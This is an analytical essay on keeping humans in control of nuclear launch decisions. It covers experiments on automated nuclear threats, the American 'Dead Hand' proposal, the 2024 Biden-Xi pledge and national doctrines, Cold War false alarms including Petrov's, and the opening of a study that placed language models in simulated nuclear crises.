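| Study | Respondents | Chance that Russia would launch if NATO crossed the line | Support for crossing the line | Chance of an accidental launch |
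|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation; 20% strongly opposed crossing, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher with automation |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
| October 2024 | 117 MPs | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference |

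Every study found some advantage for the automated threat, but only the first, which had the strongest wording, found it both more credible and more effective. For the second and third, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences saying whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. With the milder wording, the public found the automated threat more credible but was not significantly more willing to back down.

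The MPs' answers are harder to explain. According to the theory, automation makes people back down by making them believe the threat. The MPs were more willing to back down, yet they did not think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that the MPs may have thought voters would more easily forgive a retreat from an unprecedented threat. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results and did not test them.

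The researchers had expected automation to have disadvantages for the state making the threat, such as greater British support for military spending. In the first study, they found no significant difference in that support between the automated and human versions of the threat. In the 2025 working paper, automated threats did increase support for military spending, but only relative to a vague threat that didn't mention nuclear weapons. It seems that the explicit nuclear threat alarmed people and automating it added little.

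In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz describe the effects as "meaningful but modest" and put them at 9 to 13 percentage points. Their figure for the public's belief in the threat is more than 13 points, slightly above the 12.3 in the first study. It may come from the second study, since the article mentions a sample of over 1,000 people. About 42% of the public respondents in the first study still supported crossing the red line even when the threat was automated.

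The design probably exaggerates how useful an automated threat would be in a real crisis. Respondents learned from their own intelligence agencies that the system existed and was running. A real government would have to persuade its opponents of this, and it could not safely show them the source code. Its opponents would also know that it had good reason to bluff, since a believable claim brings the benefits of automation without the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge the problem but answer that a claim only has to seem possible. The invented numbers above support this answer if the target weighs small chances of catastrophe in that way.

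It is also unclear how far the results apply outside Britain or in other scenarios. The respondents were MPs and members of the public, most of them not nuclear experts, and they faced no real war. The studies do show that an automated threat could change opinions in a target country, including those of some people who vote on its policy. The option therefore has some value, but the studies don't establish how much.

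### An American proposal and the replies to it

The best-known American case for automation concerned retaliation rather than coercion. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were shrinking the time an American president would have to respond to an attack, a problem they called "attack-time compression". A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with even less warning.

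They set out four possible responses. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when it had intelligence of a coming attack, or place its own weapons close to its rivals so that they faced the same problem. The fourth was to build an AI-based command system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and the AI would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out.

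Lowther later complained that critics had attacked a straw man, since AI was only one of the article's four options and the title was meant to attract readers. The complaint is partly fair, because the article says its main concern was not which option the country chose. But about five years later, Lowther and his co-author argued for the idea more directly in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. The system proposed there has a manual mode, which speeds up warning and reminds the president of the response chosen earlier, and an automatic mode, which authorises that response by itself. In a crisis the president could switch to automatic and tell the adversary, using the same tactic as Schelling's steering wheel for deterrence.

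Critics disputed both the problem and the proposed solution. O'Brien (2019) argued in *Whither Skynet* that the new weapons had changed little. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile but slower over a long flight, so it would give the president more time. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast do endanger Washington, but they have for decades. Even if warning times had shrunk, O'Brien argued, the United States had cheaper remedies. It could rely on mobile command posts, restore mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft, or send submarines to sea with a "letter of last resort", which tells their crews what to do if the government has been destroyed.

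The critics also doubted that a machine could do the job. Horowitz told Field that an early-warning algorithm would have to learn entirely from simulated data, since no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. O'Brien added that an enemy would feed false information to American sensors before a war and destroy some of them once the war began. The Go-playing program that Lowther and McGiffin had cited did not face this problem, because a Go player can always see where the pieces are.

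Lowther replied that the limits of AI in 2019 would not last, and that people make mistakes too. He was right that AI would improve, and in August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that recent advances could easily make automated launch seem technically credible. But there are still no records of a nuclear exchange to train the software on, and better software cannot restore a satellite that the enemy has blinded. O'Brien's cheaper remedies don't depend on how good AI is, and for a country with submarines at sea they look like a better answer to Lowther's problem than automation.

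The proposal also shows that the pledge is ambiguous. Lowther and McGiffin say that their system does not give AI decision-making authority, because the president has already chosen each response. In automatic mode, however, software would judge whether an attack was happening and which scenario it matched, and missiles would launch based on that judgement. The Lima sentence does not explicitly rule out a government's claim that this satisfies the words "human control over the decision". That would be a poor reading, since the president would have chosen a response to an imagined attack without anyone deciding that a real one had begun. A state that adopted this reading would have given up even less than it seemed to.

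### An option worth more to some states than to others

The states that made the pledge are not known to have given up any plans. The value of the option they gave up depends on whether they could get the same result another way. For the United States, automated retaliation is worth little, because submarines and human delegation already make retaliation very likely. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion among specialists, similarly argues that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but that Russia does. The option is worth most to a state whose leaders fear that a first strike could kill them and destroy their weapons before they could respond.

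For coercion, though, delegating to another human is a poor substitute for an automatic threat, whose advantage is that nobody is left to change their mind. A state might find this tempting if it expected to lose a conventional war or doubted that its allies still believed its promises. The experiments suggest that the advantage would be modest, and the danger of an accidental war would offset some or all of it. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that NATO countries should not build such systems and that nuclear-armed states should agree to ban them.

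The states also haven't given up the option for good, since each could abandon the pledge at any time. For now, the pledge mainly makes it politically harder to use automation for coercion, because a leader would have to announce that a machine was in control, which would publicly break the pledge. A leader who wanted a secret system for retaliation would face that difficulty only if somebody found out.

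## How far the pledge repeats existing doctrine

A state's nuclear doctrine includes both what its forces do and what its government says publicly about when and how it would use nuclear weapons, which specialists call declaratory policy. If a state's forces had always kept humans in charge of a launch but its government had never said so, the pledge would match its practice but add to its declaratory policy. This is probably what happened with China. The United States, Britain and France had already put the rule in writing, although only two years before the Lima meeting.

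### American practice and American words

The United States routinely kept nuclear launch under human control long before anyone wrote this down as a rule about machines. Only the president can order a launch, officers work in pairs to carry out the order, and locks prevent many weapons from being armed without the correct code.

The designers of these safeguards mostly worried about people, such as a rogue officer or a thief. A coded lock stops anyone who lacks the code, but it would also open for software that had it. The two-person rule comes closer to a ban on automation because it requires two people, but it governs how crews carry out an order, not how the president decides to give one. American practice therefore kept humans in charge without settling what a machine may do.

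The U.S. Department of Defense set out the rule in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a statement of nuclear strategy that the Biden administration released that October. The department promised to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise comes at the end of a paragraph that is about accidental nuclear war and doesn't mention AI. In the same paragraph, the department wrote that the United States does not rely on launching its missiles while under attack, and that in the most plausible scenarios the president would have time for full deliberation.

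Critics doubted that the president would have so much time. In *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review*, the Union of Concerned Scientists credited the department with building forces that can survive an attack, but still put the time available at as little as ten minutes. Drozdenko (2022) said in *Biden's Nuclear Posture Review Fails to Reduce the Nuclear Threat* that Biden should have ended the president's sole authority to launch.

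In December 2024, a month after Lima, the U.S. Congress passed *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence authorisation act. The section made it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by ..." on nuclear use, or the way forces check that an order is genuine. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI for early warning networks and planning, so it was not trying to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether.

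The American law and the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima cover different stages of a launch, although *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (Nextgov, 2024) reported that they were the same policy. The law calls for human action after the president has decided, when the forces carry out the order. If software launched the missiles as soon as the president entered a code, the United States would keep to the Lima sentence but violate the principle in its own law.

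Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, described it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command. That description overlooks the Pentagon's 2022 statement. But a law is harder to undo than a posture review, because a new administration can replace a review by itself, while only Congress can repeal a law. This law is still weak, because Congress wrote only that AI "should not" compromise the principle and attached no penalty, spending limit or duty to report.

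The Trump administration restated the 2022 formula in May 2026. Since Trump and Biden belong to opposing parties, this is good evidence that the formula has become settled American policy. It is harder to know whether practice matches the words, especially at the informing stage. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) found both the United States and China opaque about the role of AI in their nuclear command systems.

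American officials have also made the policy sound older than its text. In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, the director of technology at the White House's National Security Council, said that keeping autonomous systems away from any launch decision was "long-stated U.S. policy", according to The Washington Times (2024). The Pentagon had published its sentence on the subject less than two years before. But officials such as Shanahan had said similar things earlier, so Chhabra's claim was at worst an exaggeration.

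### Britain and France

Britain and France made their commitment jointly with the United States in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "sovereign" presumably makes clear that each government decides for itself. The paper is dated 29 July 2022, about three months before the Pentagon released its own version.

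The three governments described the promise as "consistent with long-standing policy" but cited no earlier document. That description deserves some caution, because presenting a new promise as an old one makes a government look as if it had been responsible all along. But British and French practice supports it. Launch authority rests with the prime minister in Britain and the president in France. British prime ministers also write letters of last resort for their submarine commanders. The prime minister who wrote a letter might be dead by the time a commander opened it, but a person would still have to judge that the time had come to act on it.

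The two countries' later statements, in the Seoul Blueprint and in France's report to the 2026 treaty conference, therefore clearly repeat declared policy. The 2022 paper probably repeated only existing practice, unless an earlier public text states the policy.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, described the three-state promise in narrower terms. Fox News reported in *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons* that Dean said the United States had publicly committed, with Britain and France, to a decision that "would only be made by a human being". He then invited China and Russia to make a similar statement. Dean left out informing and executing the decision, so he was asking China and Russia for less than the three Western states had promised.

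### China's refusal and its change of mind

China is the best test of the claim that the pledge repeated existing doctrine, because in 2024 it agreed to a statement it had previously avoided. Before Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, press reports predicted a deal on AI and nuclear command, but none followed. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, the two governments did not even set up formal talks, and Sullivan was left to keep discussing the subject with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

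American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to talk about AI. The following month Chhabra disclosed that China did not accept the American policy on nuclear launch, and The Washington Times reported that Beijing had rejected it at the Geneva talks. In September China stayed out of the Seoul Blueprint, and Fortune presented this as a refusal of a ban in *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). China then made the statement on human control of nuclear launch for the first time in Lima, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

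These accounts of a refusal rest on what American officials said. The harshest version, that Beijing rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces, is the newspaper's paraphrase, not a quotation from Chhabra. A government can also decline to make a pledge it agrees with. Experts told GZERO Media that China had signalled at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided direct official statements about nuclear launch. The evidence shows at most that China was unwilling to make the promise, not that it wanted to let a machine launch its missiles.

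Shortly after the Woodside meeting, Lawfare offered several reasons for China's unwillingness. The United States had already committed itself to human control, so it would be giving China nothing new in exchange. The two countries had seldom discussed military AI directly, had little trust in each other, and would have struggled to verify any agreement. China may also have thought less of the offer because it came from an opponent, a tendency known as reactive devaluation.

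China has also been wary of nuclear risk reduction in general. Beijing has argued that it already poses little risk because it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and that most further measures would only make it less certain of being able to retaliate after an attack (Rust, 2025, *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*). This argument works well against a request to reveal where missiles are but badly against the pledge, since promising that a human will decide gives an enemy no information about where to aim.

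Still, China's general wariness makes it less likely that its refusal was about AI in particular. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reported that American officials were still waiting for a "substantive response" to three other proposals, and that China had declined to schedule another meeting on arms control.

Most of these reasons explain China's delay better than its change of mind. In November 2024, the United States was still offering no new limit on itself, and verification was no easier. Rust also reports an argument by Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, that China may become more willing to discuss risk reduction as it grows more confident that its arsenal could survive an attack. That might explain a gradual shift over several years, but probably not one between May and November.

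A narrower text may have helped win China's agreement. In 2023 reporters described the American goal as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which would have covered sensors and communications as well as the decision to launch. But the Deccan Herald reported that Sullivan had publicly called for a human in the decision loop that June, so the United States was already proposing something close to the narrow version when China held back.

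The setting at Lima may have mattered more. The two presidents affirmed the sentence jointly, so Xi was not endorsing a policy that Washington had written with its allies. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) also records that the two countries had recently co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI. This explanation fits the timing best, but it is a guess about motives.

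### What China does and what it declares

A year after Lima, China published its fullest recent account of its nuclear policy, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) called it the most definitive Chinese statement on nuclear weapons in about 20 years. The Chinese paper describes command of the nuclear forces as "highly centralized", with units acting strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission, the Xi-led body that commands the armed forces. It also states that China's laws and technical safeguards prevent any unauthorised or accidental launch.

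A machine that launched missiles without an order from the commission would contradict this description. The white paper is weak evidence on its own, because few governments would describe their own command system as loose. But a leadership that insists on central control has little obvious reason to give it to software in peacetime, so it is plausible that the pledge matched Chinese practice.

China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, however, had not ruled out automated launch, because it doesn't specify who would decide to use them. A machine that fired only after detecting nuclear explosions on Chinese soil could keep the promise with no human involved. The Lima sentence therefore added a restriction that was missing from China's best-known nuclear commitment.

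Chinese practice may also be changing. In the white paper, the government said it was improving early warning, command and control, and "rapid response". The Arms Control Association, in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, reported an American intelligence claim that China had put intercontinental missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. Silos are easier to target than submarines or mobile launchers, so a state that depends on silos has more reason to want to be able to launch before incoming warheads arrive. If China moved toward launching that early, its leaders could face the same short deadline as an American president, and human control would demand more of them than it did when they expected to respond only after an attack.

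The white paper does not repeat the Lima sentence. The omission is conspicuous because the paper lists several earlier nuclear declarations, including a 1998 statement with the United States that the two countries would not target their nuclear weapons at each other and a January 2022 joint statement by the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states. Beijing may have seen Lima as a diplomatic gesture rather than a standing part of its policy. Or it may not have wanted to advertise a recent agreement with the United States, which the white paper criticises throughout as "a certain country". Neither explanation would mean that China has withdrawn the pledge.

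The closest passage, in a section on military AI, calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems". The Takshashila Institution's *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025) predicts that China will interpret this as keeping a human on the loop rather than in the loop. The prediction concerns battlefield weapons such as drone swarms, and it would be unfair to apply it directly to nuclear missiles. But it is a good reason not to treat the general passage as a substitute for the Lima sentence.

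China also argued in the white paper that nuclear-weapon states differ so much in their forces and policies that "there are no measures to reduce nuclear risks that can be universally applied." Human control of launch looks like a good candidate for an exception, since it does not depend on how many warheads a state has or when it would use them. China accepted the rule alongside the United States but did not present it as an exception.

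The other three states that have made the pledge are harder to assess. The pledge probably fits practice in India and Pakistan, where councils under the prime minister hold launch authority. Russia says it already relies on human judgement, but the uncertainty about Perimeter makes that claim harder to accept without more evidence.

### The shared sentence is narrower than American doctrine

The official texts apply different standards to different parts of a launch.

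| Text | What it covers | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, July 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | "human control and involvement" |
| U.S. Department of Defense, October 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use | A human "in the loop" |
| White House, on the Lima meeting, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "human control" |
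| U.S. Congress, December 2024 | Executing the president's decisions | "positive human actions" |
| China's State Council Information Office, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems", without naming nuclear launch | "human control", with humans bearing ultimate responsibility |

The American texts are written on the assumption that the president makes the decision, so they do not state that a person must. They also set requirements for what happens before and after the decision, and the Lima sentence includes neither. Suppose software judged whether missiles were on their way and reported an attack to the president without any officer checking the data. This would violate the 2022 doctrine, because judging whether an attack is real is surely critical to informing the decision, but the Lima sentence would allow it as long as the president then made the choice.

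The Lima pledge may be stricter than existing doctrine in one respect. A person who approves whatever the computer recommends is formally "in the loop" but arguably does not control the decision. On a generous reading, "human control" therefore requires more of the person than "in the loop" does, though it applies to a smaller part of the process. Neither government has published a definition that would settle the point.

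The usual explanation needs correcting. At Lima, the United States repeated only part of its own doctrine, while China publicly declared something it had previously avoided saying. The explanation is most accurate for later statements that reuse the 2022 wording, such as the British and French endorsements of the Seoul Blueprint and the American report of May 2026.

### What repeating a doctrine can add

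Repeating a policy in a joint statement makes another government a party to it. Before Lima, an American president could have dropped the "in the loop" sentence from the next posture review without contradicting anything agreed with Beijing. If one did so now, China could object that Washington was going back on a joint statement. American officials also no longer have to persuade China that humans should decide. They can quote Xi's commitment and ask how China makes sure that, in its own systems, humans make the decision.

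A joint statement also creates a public record that readers can compare with later statements. China's 2025 white paper leaves out human control of nuclear launch, and this omission would mean very little if China had not affirmed that principle in Lima in 2024.

The record makes it harder to reverse the policy openly, since rivals would quote the earlier promise. But governments can also let a commitment fade by not mentioning it. China seems to have faced no visible consequences for leaving the sentence out of its white paper, so a government probably faces them mainly if it openly contradicts the pledge.

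Sullivan had no assurance that the Trump administration would keep the commitment. It did, but the evidence doesn't support crediting Lima for that decision. The administration repeated the longer American formula from 2022, not the Lima sentence, and by then Congress had written a related principle into law. The administration might well have said the same thing if Biden and Xi had never discussed the subject.

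Repeating a doctrine does not show that a state follows it. Two governments that keep their command systems secret can make the same pledge without learning anything about each other's software. Repetition also does not clarify terms that the original left vague. *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear*, a response to Lima from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, pointed out that a more formal agreement would first have to define autonomy. Until the United States and China do that, each can decide for itself how much of the work leading up to a launch to give to a machine.

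## What Cold War false alarms show, and how they made the rule persuasive

The Lima sentence leaves each country free to automate the work that leads up to a launch. People did much of that work during the Cold War, and in 1979, 1980 and 1983 officers rejected false computer warnings of nuclear attacks. The usual explanation for the pledge is that these alarms justify keeping humans in control and that they persuaded governments to do so. These two claims need separate evidence, because an event can justify a rule without persuading anyone to adopt it.

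### Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. These satellites, called Oko ("eye"), had become part of the warning system only that year. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the older ground radars could detect a warhead only once it rose above the horizon, which gave Soviet leaders at most 15 minutes to decide how to respond. Satellites that detected the launch itself might double that time.

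Petrov, who could not launch missiles himself, had the job of checking any warning from the satellites and reporting his assessment to the warning system's headquarters. The officers there reported to the general staff, who would consult the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, about retaliating.

An alarm went off, and Petrov's console showed an intercontinental missile launch from the United States. Four more reports followed. According to Chatham House, which relied mainly on Petrov's later interviews, he checked the readings from other satellites and they agreed. The computer also gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov looked for visual confirmation, but poor weather prevented it.

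Petrov still had several reasons to doubt the warning. He expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles and to come from more than one base. Ground radar had detected nothing, although *Nuclear false alarm*, in Physics Today, says it would have picked up the missiles only some minutes later, so this was weak evidence at first. The Soviet military had rushed the satellites into service, and he had just spent several weeks debugging the main computer. The warning's high reliability rating also worried him, because he did not think the system could be that reliable under those conditions. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

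Forden and colleagues think the satellite on watch registered sunlight as rocket exhaust. It was almost 32,000 km up and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the autumn equinox the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds above the base could reflect sunlight toward the satellite. As different clouds reflected the light, the computer counted more launches.

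The three researchers call this a guess, but it fits what the Soviet Union did next. In 1984 it apparently began using another satellite, with a very different view of the same fields, as a backup. The theory is harder to reconcile with Chatham House's statement that data from other satellites matched the warning, since a reflection that reached one satellite would normally miss the rest.

### How close the 1983 alarm came to a launch

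Arab News wrote in September 2026 that Petrov's decision "prevented an erroneous retaliatory nuclear strike". Chatham House judges that the alarm could very easily have led to nuclear war. US-Soviet relations were bad at the time. Andropov feared a surprise American attack, and as head of the KGB he had started an intelligence operation to look for signs of one. Soviet forces had also shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before the alarm.

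Soviet war plans are a good reason to doubt the dramatic version of the Petrov story. Chatham House itself reports that the Soviet Union is believed to have planned to launch under attack, not on warning. Under that plan, its leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds would not have produced any. At least three levels of command above Petrov would also have looked at the warning. If all of them had believed it, the most likely result was a "preliminary command", which would have prepared the missile forces to receive a launch order without launching anything.

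Petrov may not have kept the alarm from his superiors. Forden and colleagues think the computer may have sent it to the general staff automatically, because in Petrov's later account the staff seem to have been calling him for more information. If so, he gave them a reason not to believe an alarm they had already seen.

He probably stopped an error early, when others could still have caught it, and the evidence doesn't show that he alone prevented a war. But a preliminary command during one of the worst periods of the Cold War would have been dangerous in itself, particularly if American intelligence had noticed it.

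### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), an American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, had also raised false alarms. On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed Soviet missiles on their way, 1,400 of them according to documents published by the National Security Archive. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president.

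The missiles came from a NORAD software test that simulated a third world war and, according to the U.S. Space Force, was supposed to run on an offline backup system. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion, because the simulated attack had somehow crossed from test software into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. Officers cancelled the alert when they found that neither radars nor satellites had detected an attack (PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that officers were sceptical from the start because U.S.-Soviet tension was low.

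A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. The command's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed different numbers, and at one point it showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

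*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) found that the command posts rejected the warning within minutes because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts.

Ending the alert took much longer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, puts the episode at 33 minutes. NORAD had assessed the warning as false by 2:40, yet at 2:49 a Pentagon duty officer brought more senior commanders into the discussion, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. Three days later, NORAD reran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning recurred. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again. A White House memo from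 that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), described the new data as "almost identical" to the old.

One of these alarms nearly reached President Jimmy Carter. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke to a call from a military assistant, William Odom, who reported 250 Soviet missiles and then, in a second call, 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date looks more likely because the faulty chip behind the June alarm turned zeros into 2s, which could easily produce 2,200, and because Odom says in documents the Archive released later that he monitored the June conference call.

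Officials disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war. In 1985 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" (GAO). Both descriptions can be accurate, because a crew can start a bomber's engines prematurely without bringing the country close to war.

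### The odds that an alarm is real

Petrov spoke of 50/50 odds. The odds an officer should give depend on how often attacks happen compared with false alarms, which statisticians call the base rate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system never misses a real attack but raises one false alarm a year, and that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. Over 1,000 years, the system would raise on average 1,000 false alarms and one real one. An officer who knows only that the alarm has gone off should therefore put the chance of a real attack at 1 in 1,001, even though the system never misses one.

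The size of the reported attack affects how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with about five missiles, since a small strike leaves the enemy able to hit back, but that half of all false alarms look that small. Over 100,000 years there would be 100 attacks, one of them small, and 100,000 false alarms, 50,000 of them small. Only about 1 in 50,000 alarms reporting five missiles would then be real.

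A fixed base rate is misleading during a crisis, when an attack is more likely than usual. The table repeats the calculation for a very dangerous year.

| Chance of a real attack that year | Chance that any alarm is real | Chance that a five-missile alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 50 | About 1 in 50 | About 1 in 2,500 |

Even in the dangerous year, Petrov's alarm was very unlikely to be real. Under these assumptions, his 50/50 estimate would be right only if attacks were about 50 times as common as false alarms. His reasons for doubting the alarm were much better than his estimate, which reflected how the night felt.

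The American officers did not have the clue that helped Petrov, because their screens showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. If 99 in 100 real attacks and half of false alarms appear large, about 1 in 500 large alarms is real. The officers could rule out an attack because the satellites and radars detected no missiles. If those sensors would all miss a large attack only once in 1,000 times, the lack of any detection lowers the chance of a real attack to about 1 in 500,000.

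False alarms happened far more often than once a year if minor ones count. Hart and Goldwater report that in the 18 months to June 1980, command posts held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Four times in that period, they called in senior commanders. One of the four cases involved real Soviet missiles, fired in a training exercise, but none was an attack.

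The right response to a warning depends on whether the response can be reversed, as well as on the odds of an attack. A small chance of losing the bombers on the ground may justify starting their engines, which the crews can shut down again, but it cannot justify launching missiles that nobody can recall, especially for a country whose submarines would survive to retaliate later.

### From the alarms to the rule

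The false alarms are good evidence against letting a warning system launch missiles by itself. In each case the computer output was wrong for a reason its designers had not expected, and people rejected it by comparing it with other information. Petrov compared it with his idea of what an American attack would look like, and the Americans checked the raw sensor data.

But these people were informing those who might have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the alarms mainly support a rule about keeping humans involved in informing that decision. Under the Lima sentence, the Soviet Union could have replaced Petrov with software as long as Andropov made the final choice. The broader American, British and French text of 2022 would have done much more to keep a human in Petrov's role.

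The 1980 alarm is also weaker support for human judgement than Petrov's. Checking a display against the sensors is simple enough for software, and NORAD automated some of the checking afterwards. It added programs that traced each outgoing message and an alert that sounded if a real attack message left the building. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes how NORAD also separated software testing from the live system to prevent a repeat of the 1979 false alarm.

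The 2023 reconstruction of the June alarms reaches the gloomier conclusion that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers could see that the sensors were detecting no missiles, but they kept following their checklists, which didn't cover what to do when nobody trusted the display. If sophisticated AI had produced the display, calling NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the AI produced it either.

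We also hear only about false alarms that ended well. If an officer had believed one and started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. A collection of near misses therefore makes human judgement look more reliable than it is.

Humans were in control at every step when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that same month, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet radar operators had been tracking an American reconnaissance plane and confused it with the airliner, which had strayed off course. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights, but nobody on the ground took them as a sign that the plane might be civilian, and the pilot was ordered to fire.

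This weakens any argument that people are reliable, but it does not show that software would do better. No country is known to have let a machine make these decisions, so there is no record of machine mistakes to compare with human ones. The case for human control is stronger if it rests on several independent checks, some of them human, than if it rests on the judgment of the person on duty.

People also helped cause the alarms. They let test data reach live screens, designed a test message that looked like an attack, and put satellites into service before they were ready. Taking people out of the launch decision would not prevent these errors, because people would still design and test the software, but it would remove the officers who might notice them.

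A more serious challenge is that a programmer could write Petrov's reasoning into the software. The base-rate calculation takes a few lines of code, and a rule to treat five-missile attacks as suspect takes one. Chatham House accepts that designers could program in the number of missiles, but doubts that they could anticipate every situation. The GAO made a similar point about a false alarm caused by a falling rocket body: "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Petrov doubted the computer's rating of its own reliability as well as its count of missiles. Designers can build software that allows for sensor errors, but they have to imagine in advance how the sensors might fail, and nobody had planned for sunlight reflecting off clouds.

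People miss unforeseen failures too, and a modern system trained on decades of false alarms might well recognise the next one better than a tired officer would. This supports giving the officer such a system, but it is a poor argument for removing the officer, because an enemy who learned that the software ignored five-missile attacks could launch five missiles. The same trick might fool an officer, but an enemy with a copy of the software could test it in advance, which is impossible with a person.

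It was also partly luck that Petrov was on duty. He was covering for a sick colleague, and he was an engineer who knew how the computer went wrong. Chatham House quotes the nuclear security expert Bruce Blair, who believed Petrov had not been trained to respond "by checking boxes and accepting computers' assessments as final". Petrov similarly told the BBC that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night."

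If another officer would have confirmed the attack, requiring a human is not enough. States would also have to choose people who understand the equipment and give them time and permission to disbelieve its warnings. Still, a chain of command has several chances to catch an error because officers can reach different conclusions, whereas identical software at every level would probably make the same mistake each time.

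A last argument for human control is that a person, unlike a program, can be responsible for a launch. The political theorist Elke Schwarz told Arab News that AI will make people feel less responsible for mistakes, which could make them more willing to use force. An officer who knows he would be partly responsible for a war has a strong reason to check the warning again.

Petrov's own treatment complicates this argument. His superiors investigated him, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for the satellites' flaws. He also said that nobody would have criticised him for passing the warning on, so the Soviet system exposed him to more blame for the right decision than for the wrong one. Responsibility improves judgement only if officers are not punished for doubting their instruments.

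### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can study how AI models act as leaders of imaginary countries, though they can't rerun the 1983 false alarm with an AI in Petrov's place. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War.

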